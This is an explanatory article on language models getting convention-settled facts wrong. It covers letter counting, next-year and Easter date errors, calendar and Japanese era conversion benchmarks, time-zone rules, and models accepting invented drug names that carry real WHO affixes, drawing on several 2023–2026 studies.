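# When language models get facts wrong that a definition or convention settles

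## Facts that need only a rule, and why errors on them are informative

Large language models sometimes give wrong answers to questions that a definition or convention settles. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told them to give a number only if they knew. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The correct answer is 1, and finding it takes no outside knowledge except how to count.

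A fact is fixed by definition or convention if it follows from what words mean, a thing's name, or a rule people have adopted. For example, the year after 2026 is 2027, and Good Friday is a Friday. No rule yields an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, so a learner has to pick up each one separately. If a model gets a stranger's birthday wrong, the most likely explanation is that the date was rare in its training text or absent from it. That explanation is much weaker when the model miscounts the letters in a word. Researchers therefore use errors on rule-governed facts to ask whether a model holds connected knowledge or only recalls familiar wording.

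### Meaning, decision and name

Some of these facts are true by meaning. A triangle has three sides because that is what "triangle" means, and if Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. Philosophers call such sentences analytic, and call sentences synthetic if their truth also depends on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an analytic sentence and "Pediatricians are rich" as a synthetic one. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) attacked the belief that there is a fundamental split between the two, and philosophers still argue about it. Language models can be tested on these facts without settling that debate, as long as competent speakers agree on the answers.

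Other facts are true because somebody decided them. Kosovo's telephone code is +383 only because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, assigned it. Under the ITU's *Criteria and procedures for the reservation, assignment and reclamation* of country codes, the director of its standardization bureau assigns codes and can take them back. Practice can lag behind the date of a decision. The ITU published Kosovo's code in December 2016, yet the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Country Code for Kosovo* (2019) still carried a request from Kosovo's regulator that operators who had not yet switched use only +383.

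To a learner, a single country code looks much like a birthday, because nobody can work out by reasoning that Kosovo's code is 383. But the code was set by a decision, and knowing that decision also answers other questions, such as which country a number beginning +383 belongs to, or whether a caller who dials a different code for Kosovo is using the current one. Some decisions answer many more questions, as the leap-year rule does by fixing the length of every February, past and future.

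A third group of facts can be read off a name, although a name is only evidence, not proof. Meaning and decision make a fact true, while a name only helps someone find it out. Good Friday falls on a Friday because churches keep it two days before Easter Sunday, and the name happens to record this. Other names are misleading if taken literally. The Hundred Years' War lasted 116 years, from 1337 to 1453. The October Revolution began on 25 October 1917 by the Julian calendar that Russia then used, but on 7 November by the Gregorian calendar that most of the world uses now. A model that took every name literally would get Good Friday right and the Hundred Years' War wrong, so a fair test of reading names needs both kinds of question.

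### How a convention reaches a language model

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network goes through an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that no statement in this text is labeled true or false, so the network gets only examples of fluent language.

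The network learns the convention about Good Friday from thousands of separate sentences rather than from a rulebook. These sentences come from sources such as bank holiday notices, church timetables, news stories about closed stock exchanges, and an occasional encyclopedia entry that states the rule outright. Each sentence shifts the weights a little. A model's stored knowledge is what it can later recall from those weights, as opposed to text in its prompt or results from a tool such as web search.

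Training could give a model structured knowledge, in which answers to related questions are right or wrong together, as the rule linking them requires. It could instead produce shallow pattern-matching, in which the model answers from wording or associations that were frequent in its training data, without using the rule that settles the question. The two may give the same answer to a familiar question, but their answers differ when the wording is unusual or the common association leads to the wrong answer.

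There is some direct evidence that one network can both recall facts and apply procedures. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining text. For each of 80 questions, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of these questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The other half were simple mathematics problems, such as two-step sums and finding the slope of a line, and the top documents almost never contained the answer. They often contained worked procedures, in formulae or code, and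 a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others.

That looks much more like using a rule than looking up an answer. But the experiment tested modest models on tasks they already did well, and it sampled only a small part of their training text. Conventions also don't fit neatly into either half of the experiment, because a question about a date or a family relation often needs both a recalled fact and a procedure.

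### Errors with a pattern behind them and errors without one

Kalai and colleagues explain why some errors should fade as models learn and others should not. Their idea is to turn a text generator into a judge. Take a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The judge will misclassify some share of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the generator's own error rate is tied to that share:

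error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model puts on statements above the threshold and their real share of the text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. So if a judge can do no better than chance on a group of facts, with a misclassification rate near one half, the generator will be wrong on nearly all of them.

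Where a pattern exists, the judge can learn it and the bound falls towards zero. Spelling follows patterns, and OpenAI notes that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts have no such pattern, so each one has to be learned separately. The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

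This does not make such errors inevitable in a finished product, because a model can always output "I don't know". But most of the benchmarks that developers care about give no credit for that reply, so guessing tends to raise a model's score. As a result, a model that lacks a fact often gives a confident wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK takes a simple rule and no rare facts, since the word is in the question, but the model had not mastered the pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor fit between model and task, partly because the network receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before its answer, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training text, as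 the paper assumes, a lack of data can't explain the first model's error.

### Getting a fact into the weights, and out again

Most questions about conventions also need some ordinary fact to apply the rule to. To say whether a person's birth year was odd, for example, a model needs the year. Even when a model has read a fact, it can fail to use it in several ways.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, birth city and university. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography in one fixed form, the models could reproduce the text but failed almost every question about it. Accuracy rose sharply when the biographies came in varied wordings and sentence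 orders. Mixing the questions into the original training raised accuracy to 86.6%, even with a single biography per person.

Repetition matters as well as variety. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tracked two abilities: producing the answer, and recognising it when someone else proposes it. Recognition always came first, so for a period a model could confirm a fact it could not yet state. The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both did better on stock-index closing prices, which many web pages repeat, than on winning lottery numbers, which few pages repeat. Models also lose some facts while learning others. Experiments in *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, found that models gained some facts that occurred ten times or fewer in a stretch of training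 and lost others that occurred more than a thousand times.

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Requiring four correct answers is a demanding standard, but the results show that we need to check before concluding that a model lacks a fact.

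### Four causes of a wrong answer

A model that answers yes to "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" is wrong, because Biden was born in 1942. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, separate three explanations: the model has not learned the birth year, it has not learned what "odd" means, or it has learned both and still fails. Another possible explanation, which they do not include, is a wrong default. A default is the reading or value a model assumes when the question leaves it open. Here the model may have taken "Joe Biden" to mean Biden's father, who was also called Joseph Biden and was born in 1915.

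| Cause | What has gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The model cannot tell odd numbers from even ones | Ask "Is 1942 odd?", and the same for other years |
| Missing input | The model has no birth year for Biden, or a wrong one | Ask "In what year was Joe Biden born?" |
| Failed combination | The model has the rule and the year but does not put them together | See whether the error survives the other checks |
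| Wrong default | The model answers about a different Joe Biden | Ask about "Joe Biden, the 46th US president" |

An error bears directly on structured knowledge only when the model fails to combine facts it has. A model without the birth year lacks one arbitrary fact, and a model without the rule has a gap in its arithmetic or its English. A model that answered about the father may have reasoned correctly. But if a model gives 1942 when asked for the year, classifies 1942 as even, and still answers yes to the original question, it has two pieces of knowledge that should settle a third but don't. Such a failure is plausible because a 2023 version of GPT-4 did little better than chance on a similar question about birth months when it had to answer immediately.

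The checks are easy to get wrong. For the input, asking "Was Biden born in 1942?" is too generous, since models can recognise facts that they cannot produce. Such a question can also mislead because a model may accept more than one answer. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed answer to a fact, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. An open question is safer, and it should be asked under the same conditions as the main one. If the model may write out its reasoning in the check but not in the test, passing the check doesn't show that it could recall the fact in the test, because Calderon and colleagues found that such reasoning brings back many facts that a direct question does not.

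Even then, a model might recall the year when asked only for that, but fail to recall it while answering another question. It is hard to say whether this is a missing input or a failed combination. It helps to add the year to the prompt, as in "Joe Biden was born in 1942. Was that an odd year?" If the model now answers correctly, it can apply the rule to a year it is given, and the weak point is recalling the stored year and applying the rule to it. When the question is whether a model's knowledge is coherent, that counts as a failure to combine what it knows.

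A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined a fact with a rule. The model may have seen a sentence in training that says Biden's birth year is an even number, and simply recalled it. It may also have guessed, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A single question about a famous person therefore shows very little, whether the model gets it right or wrong. This is why Allen-Zhu and Li use invented people. The experimenter knows exactly which sentences were in the training text and can make sure that none of them states the answer to the test question.

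Wrong defaults are a common problem with conventions, even if the one in Biden's case may look like a technicality because few people would ask about his father. A model that places the October Revolution in October has the right month by the Julian calendar, and a model that gives an American emergency number to someone in France may still be able to give the French one. One can test this by adding the missing detail to the question and asking again. If the new answer is right, the model had the knowledge but answered the wrong version of the question the first time.

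## Calendars: "Is 2027 next year?" and the dates of named days

To answer "Is 2027 next year?" in 2026, a model needs only the current year and the rule that years go up by one. Landymore (2026) reports in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* that three widely used AI systems answered "No" in January 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, gave the current year correctly as 2026 but listed 2028 as next year and 2027 as the year after that. Another overview gave the current year as 2025 "as of early 2026".

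ChatGPT, running the free version of GPT-5.2, also opened with "No" but corrected itself in the same reply. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first denied that 2027 was next year, then gave the date as Thursday, 15 January 2026, wrote that next year would therefore be 2027, and reversed its answer. The overviews contained no such correction, and Reddit posts showed the error lasting well over a week. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly, although Landymore describes asking it "what next year is", which may have been an open question rather than the yes-or-no one.

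AI Overviews had made a similar mistake eight months earlier. On Thursday, 29 May 2025, Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) showed an overview that gave the right date but called it a Wednesday. The overview cited Google's homepage, which did not show the day. For the query "Is it 2025?", one overview both denied and confirmed that it was 2025, and another gave the date as 28 May 2024. By the next day the query returned the right answer, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025), and a Google spokesperson said the company uses such examples to update its systems. Any such updates did not prevent the later error about 2027.

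The error about 2027 also came back. AIChief's *Google AI's Temporal Glitch*, an undated summary of a report in The Verge, describes overviews that again put 2027 two years away. It also says that Google was still withholding overviews for the search term "disregard". Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, dates a related fault, with words such as "ignore", to May 2026, so the 2027 error probably returned around the middle of that year.

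### Three possible causes

One possible cause is that the system did not have today's date. A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so the date has to come from outside. Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025), in *PRIMETIME*, note that chat services typically insert it into the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the user's question. Without it, a model may fall back on a default, such as a year common in its training text. This could explain the overview that gave the year as 2025. It can't explain the overview that gave the year as 2026, or the error by Claude, which gave the full date correctly.

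Another possible explanation is that the model copied from old web pages. "2027 is two years away" was true throughout 2025, and pages that said so then are still online. AIChief reports that the later overviews cited old Instagram and Reddit posts mocking the same mistake, which supports this explanation. Such posts usually repeat the wrong answer, so they may have become a source for the error.

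Other tests show search-based systems repeating outdated facts. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* found that 242 of 1,500 answers about facts that had changed were outdated or wrong. In one run, Google's AI Mode gave Germany's standard VAT rate correctly but got the restaurant rate wrong, because the law had changed on 1 January 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of chatbots on fresh news, sorted 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. Two categories, one of which was failure to find relevant pages, accounted for more than 70% of the errors. Neither test was about calendars, but both make copying a plausible cause of calendar errors.

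Copying does not explain why an overview called 2028 "next year", though, because there would have been no reason for a page written in 2025 or 2026 to do so. The model had already written that 2027 was two years away, and it more likely produced 2028 to be consistent with that, since some other year then had to be next.

That points to the remaining cause, which is answering "No" before working anything out. A model writes its reply one token at a time, each based on the text so far, so if the first word is the verdict, the model has to choose it without any written working. ChatGPT's and Claude's replies fit this explanation well. Both began with "No", wrote out the current year and the next, and then changed the verdict. Claude had the input and the rule, and it combined them after writing both out.

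None of the reports establishes why the models answered "No" to "Is 2027 next year?", but it may be because "No" is the correct answer in every year except 2026. A model that answers from what was true in most of its training text will therefore answer "No", even if its prompt contains the right date. This would also explain why systems from three companies made the same mistake. A misreading of the question is less likely. "Next year" can mean a fiscal year, which starts on different dates in different countries, but no reply mentioned one.

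The reports don't include the prompts or web pages that the systems received, so they can't show how much each cause contributed. Asking again with search turned off, or with the date in the question, would help separate the causes.

The overview that put 2028 before 2027 also correctly described 2027 as a common year starting on a Friday. The year 2026 began on a Thursday and has 365 days, one more than 52 weeks, so 2027 begins one weekday later. Working that out is harder than adding one to 2026, but the description closely resembles the standard opening of Wikipedia's articles on years, so the model may have recalled or copied it whole.

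### Working out Easter 2026

Suppose an assistant puts Easter 2026 on 20 April. That was the date in 2025, so the error could easily come from a year-old web page. The correct date follows from the Western churches' rule that Easter is the first Sunday after the first full moon on or after 21 March. The churches take this full moon from a fixed table rather than from observation, so anyone can calculate the date in advance.

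The table repeats every 19 years, because 19 years are almost exactly 235 lunar months. For the years 1900 to 2199, a short formula reproduces it, apart from a one-day correction in a few years:

a = remainder of (year ÷ 19)

d = remainder of ((19a + 24) ÷ 30)

church full moon = 21 March + d days

Dividing 2026 by 19 leaves a remainder of 12, so a = 12. Then 19 × 12 + 24 = 252, and dividing 252 by 30 also leaves 12. The church full moon of 2026 therefore falls 12 days after 21 March, on 2 April.

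The next step is to find the weekday of 2 April by counting from 15 January 2026, which Claude correctly identified as a Thursday. There are 16 days left in January, 28 in February, 31 in March and 2 in April. That makes 77 days, or exactly 11 weeks, so 2 April is also a Thursday. Easter is the first Sunday after it, 5 April.

Rejecting 20 April takes much less work. It is two weeks and four days after Thursday, 2 April, so it is a Monday, and the name "Easter Sunday" is enough to rule it out. Names can mislead, as "the Hundred Years' War" does, but the rule for Easter does require a Sunday. The wrong date would also put Good Friday on a Saturday.

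The same check catches every Easter date copied from the previous year. A date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between, so a date that was a Sunday last year can't be a Sunday this year. A model could therefore reject the old date without calculating Easter from the lunar cycle.

The answer of 20 April for Easter 2026 is wrong even if the question meant Orthodox Easter. Most Orthodox churches calculate Easter with the older Julian calendar, and in 2026 their date was 12 April. The Western and Orthodox dates both fell on 20 April in 2025.

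### Familiar dates and dates that need calculation

Single errors like these can't show how often a model calculates a date rather than recalling it. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers about familiar dates with their answers about less familiar dates that follow from the same rules.

In an early comparison, *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) gave seven models images of full-year calendars for ten years, with six questions about each. Some questions were about the weekday of Christmas or New Year's Day. Others were about the 100th or 153rd day of the year, which a model has to find by counting. The 100th day is 10 April in an ordinary year and 9 April in a leap year.

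OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got 80% of the calendar questions right. The next best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 47%, and the three open models scored between 12% and 20%. Guessing a weekday at random would give about 14%. The commercial models did better on famous holidays than on days that needed counting, which Saxena and colleagues thought might reflect memorised patterns. But there were only 60 questions, and a model could also fail by misreading the picture. The models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

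*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) is a much larger test and uses no pictures. It covers conversion between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars. A typical question gave today's date in one calendar and asked for the date some days or weeks later in another. Other questions asked for the date of a festival up to five years away. Miao and colleagues set "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions.

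Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, averaged 34.5%. They did better on past dates than on future ones, and better when converting from the Gregorian calendar than into it. Four of the six also did better on festivals than on ordinary dates. These results are consistent with models recalling dates from their training text. The rules of these calendars are the same for 2055 as for 1985, but far more text mentions dates in 1985. The drop on future dates could also occur because models count forward from a memorized date and make more mistakes as the distance grows.

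In SPAN, the questions that ask for a date are a better measure than the yes-or-no questions. Models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the yes-or-no questions, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the 50% chance of guessing right. But the correct answer to every one of these questions was "Yes", so a model that tended to answer "Yes" would score well without converting any dates, and one that tended to answer "No", as in January 2026, would score badly.

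### Japanese era years

Japan's traditional calendar, the *wareki*, makes it easier to see which step fails. It counts years from the start of an era, and in modern Japan a new era begins with a new emperor. The Heisei era began in 1989 and ended on 30 April 2019, in its 31st year. The Reiwa era began the next day, so 2020 is Reiwa 2. Converting a Heisei year to a Western one only requires adding 1988, but a model that converts dates across eras also needs to know when one era ended and the next began.

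Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, tested eleven models on three tasks. Five specialised in Japanese, four were mainly English, and two were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The simplest task was converting a Gregorian year into a Japanese era year. The Japanese models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at it, but some of the English models failed.

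The next task asked for the date ten years after a given one, always with a change of era in between. Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7, but several models gave impossible years such as Heisei 37. They had added ten correctly but missed the end of Heisei in 2019. Text written before anyone knew when the era would end could use such years for future dates, which may have encouraged the mistake. The best Japanese model scored 99% across the latest change of era and 82% across the one before. The arithmetic is the same for the changes of 1912 and 1926, but all the Japanese and English models did badly on them.

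Sasaki and colleagues could search the training text of that Japanese model, and they found that its accuracy rose with how often years of the later era appeared there (a correlation of 0.996). This supports the idea that the model relied on familiar wording, but the correlation is based on only four changes of era. Older eras also differ from recent ones in other ways, so frequency may not fully explain the result.

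The last task asked for the birth years of well-known Japanese people in both the Gregorian calendar and the Japanese era calendar. Every model did better with Gregorian years. Sasaki and colleagues then looked only at people whose era year a model had recalled correctly. Some Japanese models also gave the right Gregorian year for more than 80% of these people, but others did so for only about half.

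That is a clear lack of consistency, because the two years express the same fact in different notation. It also looks like a failure to combine what the models had learned, since they could convert Gregorian years to era years almost perfectly and so had learned how the two calendars line up. But the birth-year comparison needs the opposite conversion, and a model can be weaker in one direction than the other.

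### Clock changes and time zones

Some calendar rules don't follow ordinary arithmetic. When clocks go forward in spring, one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m., because the clocks skip an hour. When they go back in autumn, an hour repeats, so "1:30 a.m." can mean two different moments. Nepal is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of Universal Time. Under the international standard for numbering weeks, 1 January 2021 belongs to the last week of 2020.

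*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven mostly small models on such cases. A program generated one set of questions from templates. GPT-5 Pro wrote the other, a set of 500 realistic scenarios that three people checked. The models had no tools and could write at most 128 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers on the realistic set.

| Model | Question only | With rules and answer format | With eight examples |
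|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 28.8 | 42.2 |

The first column understates what the smaller models could do. Llama scored zero because it repeated the prompt instead of answering, and Qwen gave fewer than a third of its answers in a valid form. But when the prompt included the rules and format, every answer from Phi-4 had a valid form, and more than half were still wrong. GPT-5-nano's apparent decline in the last column is also misleading, because its run produced answers to only 412 of the 500 questions and the scoring counted the rest as wrong. It got about 82% of the 412 right.

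After extra training on about 60,000 template questions, four small models got between 75% and 87% of new template questions right. The three with usable results on the realistic scenarios scored only 37% to 45% on those, with Llama falling from 86.6% to 39.6%. If a model had learned the rule for clock changes, new wording should not have mattered so much.

Part of the drop occurs because the two sets use different formats for week-number answers, but this affects only 25 of the 500 scenarios. Most of the drop therefore suggests that the models had learned the templates better than the rules behind them.

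### How a date reaches the model

Models may also get dates wrong because of the way they receive them. Kalai and colleagues partly blamed tokens for the miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK, and dates can be split into several tokens too. Google's Gemma 3, for example, receives "2034" as four separate digits and "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, in three pieces.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared this explanation with one about the network's internal representation of time. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in four formats per language, which made 15,000 questions. The tasks were adding and subtracting dates, converting time zones, and putting events in order. They had 20 models answer without writing out their reasoning.

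For each model, Bhatia and colleagues measured fragmentation, meaning how badly the tokens broke up the day, month and year, and how neatly the network arranged dates in order internally. To measure the ordering, they checked how well a simple linear formula could recover the day, month or year from the numbers the network computes as it reads a date. If the formula works well, later years lie further along a line, which could make adding and subtracting easier.

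The better predictor of accuracy at date arithmetic depended on the language. In Hausa and Arabic, models that split dates up more did much worse, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.89, but in English the correlation was only −0.17. The models' internal ordering of time had a correlation with accuracy of 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but 0.10 in Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that split dates are the main obstacle in languages with little training text, while the internal representation matters more in languages with plenty.

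This makes token splitting an unlikely cause of the error about 2027, which arose in English. The study measured only correlations, so it can't prove that either factor causes errors. Its group of languages with little training text contains only Arabic and Hausa. Some scores are also odd. GPT-4o did worse in English (54%) than in Arabic (71%), and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored far below one with 4 billion. Differences in how models phrased their answers, or mistakes by the model that marked them, may have affected the results.

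### Reasoning and calendar tools

Writing out the steps helps with dates, but a few lines of working are not always enough. The six models in SPAN averaged 34.5% even with some reasoning, typically writing 150 to 300 tokens per answer. With much longer reasoning, o1 reached 59%. Converting a Hebrew date takes many small steps, and getting one month's length wrong makes the answer wrong. Web search helped little. GPT-4o with Bing scored 44%, and on future dates it did less than one percentage point better than without search.

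Code made a far larger difference. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a calendar function and had it write a short program for each question. A computer ran the program, and GPT-4o used the result to write its answer. Accuracy rose to 95%. The same function had produced the answer key, so the score measures how well GPT-4o could turn a question into the right function call, not how well it had learned the Hebrew calendar. That is usually enough for someone who only wants the date. The Islamic calendar is an exception because some countries begin a month when observers see the new moon, so the local date can differ from a calculated one by a day.

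A model's own abilities still matter when it has tools. Gaere and von Wangenheim asked models to turn untidy dates, such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45", into a standard format. The best of six ordinary date-reading programs scored 36%, while GPT-5 scored between 89% and 98%, depending on the wording of the prompt. It makes sense for the model to interpret the question and for code to do the arithmetic.

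Small models can learn the arithmetic too, at least in a narrow form. Gaere and von Wangenheim trained small Qwen models on generated examples of adding 250 days to a date, and the models then made no errors on new dates. But the test questions came from the same generator as the training examples, and the results of *When 1+1 ≠ 2* suggest that the skill may not carry over to questions worded differently.

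None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are most useful for showing which conditions help. The results fairly consistently show that models are most reliable on dates when they have today's date and either reason at length or run code. A model writing a quick search summary may do neither, especially for a question as easy as "Is 2027 next year?".

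## Names and official lists: invented drugs and the seahorse emoji

A doctor who sees the name amoxicillin for the first time can tell from its ending that the drug is a penicillin. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives medicinal substances international nonproprietary names, which stay the same whichever company makes the drug. It reserves many endings for particular classes of drug. For example, the names of penicillins end in -cillin, and the names of a family of cancer drugs that block enzymes involved in cell division end in -ciclib.

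A drug whose official name ends in -cillin is a penicillin, but a word that ends in -cillin need not be the name of a drug. "Dimicillin" fits the pattern, yet no such drug exists. A model can therefore apply the convention correctly and still wrongly treat a well-formed name as proof that the drug is real.

### Invented drugs with real endings

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested models for this mistake. They started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 drug-name affixes, which gives an example drug and a class definition for each. They made up two names for almost every example. One joined an invented first part, or stem, to the real ending, so that ampicillin became "dimicillin". The other was entirely nonsense, such as "dimiglimto". The invented stems appeared in neither Wikipedia nor Merriam-Webster, and Google searches found no medicine with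 any of the names that had real endings.

The ten models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and several models with 4 to 7 billion weights, three of which had extra medical training. A multiple-choice task asked questions such as "What is dimicillin?" and offered four options: the definition that fits the drug name's ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". An open task asked, as a patient might, whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a condition that the real drug treats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each open answer treated the name as a real medicine, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% of 300 answers.

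In both tasks, models accepted nonsense names less often than invented names with a real ending. On the multiple-choice questions, the larger models chose the definition that fits the ending more often than the 7-billion-weight models did, so greater size did not remove the problem. On the open questions, Qwen2.5-7B treated 36% of the invented drugs and about 74% of the real drugs as real, while OLMo-3-7B treated 39% of the invented drugs and about 55% of the real drugs as real. Meditron3-7B, a version of Qwen with medical training, accepted 71% of the invented drugs, but it also accepted many nonsense names, so its errors seem to come largely from a tendency to accept any name in a medical question.

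The effect also appeared without a medical setting, when the question was only "What is dimicillin?" Some models even accepted "tablecillin", although "table" is a familiar word with no medical meaning. Asking for a rationale before the answer made models more cautious, but they also rejected slightly more real drugs.

It is less clear how many endings reliably have this effect. Mo and colleagues tried each ending with ten invented stems on OLMo and Qwen. They write in the main text that few endings gave stable results, but in the appendix that stable results were widespread. In both places, they report that the strongest effects often came from endings for drugs that inhibit a specific protein. These endings reveal a lot about how a drug works.

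Connecting "dimicillin" with penicillins is arguably right, and an unfamiliar drug might be real because new drugs reach the market after a model's training ends. A model can therefore answer that the ending suggests a penicillin but that it has no record of the drug. Few models did this. Among the answers that treated an invented drug as real, only 1.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's expressed any uncertainty, compared with 27% of OLMo's and 34% of Meditron's. All three models' answers expressed uncertainty slightly more often about real drugs than about invented ones.

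Mo and colleagues also checked the claims in 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real. In 31% of the answers, every claim came from some real drug, and another 47% mixed real claims with made-up ones. Models often presented the invented name as another name for a real drug and then described that drug. Such an answer can sound convincing because much of it is true of a real drug.

### How much of the answer comes from the ending

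A model may also rely on the ending when the drug is real. To measure this, Mo and colleagues compared four versions of each name, combining a real or nonsense stem with a real or nonsense ending. The formulas below label the stem first and the ending second, using R for real and N for nonsense. P(NR), for example, is the probability of the target answer when the stem is nonsense and the ending is real. The target answer is the correct definition in the multiple-choice task and "Yes" in the open one.

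affix score = (P(NR) − P(NN)) ÷ (P(RR) − P(NN))

stem score = (P(RN) − P(NN)) ÷ (P(RR) − P(NN))

whole-name score = (P(RR) − P(NR) − P(RN) + P(NN)) ÷ (P(RR) − P(NN))

The denominator of each fraction is the total difference that the real name makes compared with nonsense. The affix score is the share of this difference that the ending produces alone, and the stem score is the share from the stem alone. The whole-name score is the remaining share, which appears only when the right stem and ending occur together. The three scores always add up to 1.

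Suppose a model gives the penicillin definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin and 0.7 for dimicillin. Suppose it also gives 0.2 for a name with the real stem and a nonsense ending, and 0.1 for complete nonsense. The total difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The scores are then:

affix score = (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

stem score = (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125

whole-name score = (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125

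Three quarters of the effect of the name "ampicillin" would therefore come from its ending.

Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten sets of nonsense parts for each of 653 real drugs. They classed a drug as giving no signal if the total difference was not reliably above 0.1. Otherwise, they put it in the category of its highest score if that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest, and called it mixed if not. The table shows how many drugs fell into each category.

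| Model and task | Ending | Whole name | Stem | Mixed | No reliable signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo, open | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen, open | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron, open | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

The last column is the largest in every row. For these drugs, the models gained nothing reliable from the real name. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo and Qwen gave the correct definition the highest probability only 24% and 21% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among four options. The explanation is different for Meditron's 474 drugs in the open task. Meditron treated 83% of them as real, but it accepted nonsense so readily that the real name made little difference.

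When the models relied mostly on the ending of a drug's name, they usually chose the right class. Their accuracy on these drugs in the multiple-choice task was between 87% and 93%, almost the same as on drugs they recognised by the whole name. This is expected, because official endings are meant to indicate the class. On the open questions, OLMo treated 59% of the drugs in the "ending" category as real, compared with 70% of those in the "whole name" category. Whether a drug suits a particular condition can depend on details that its ending doesn't reveal.

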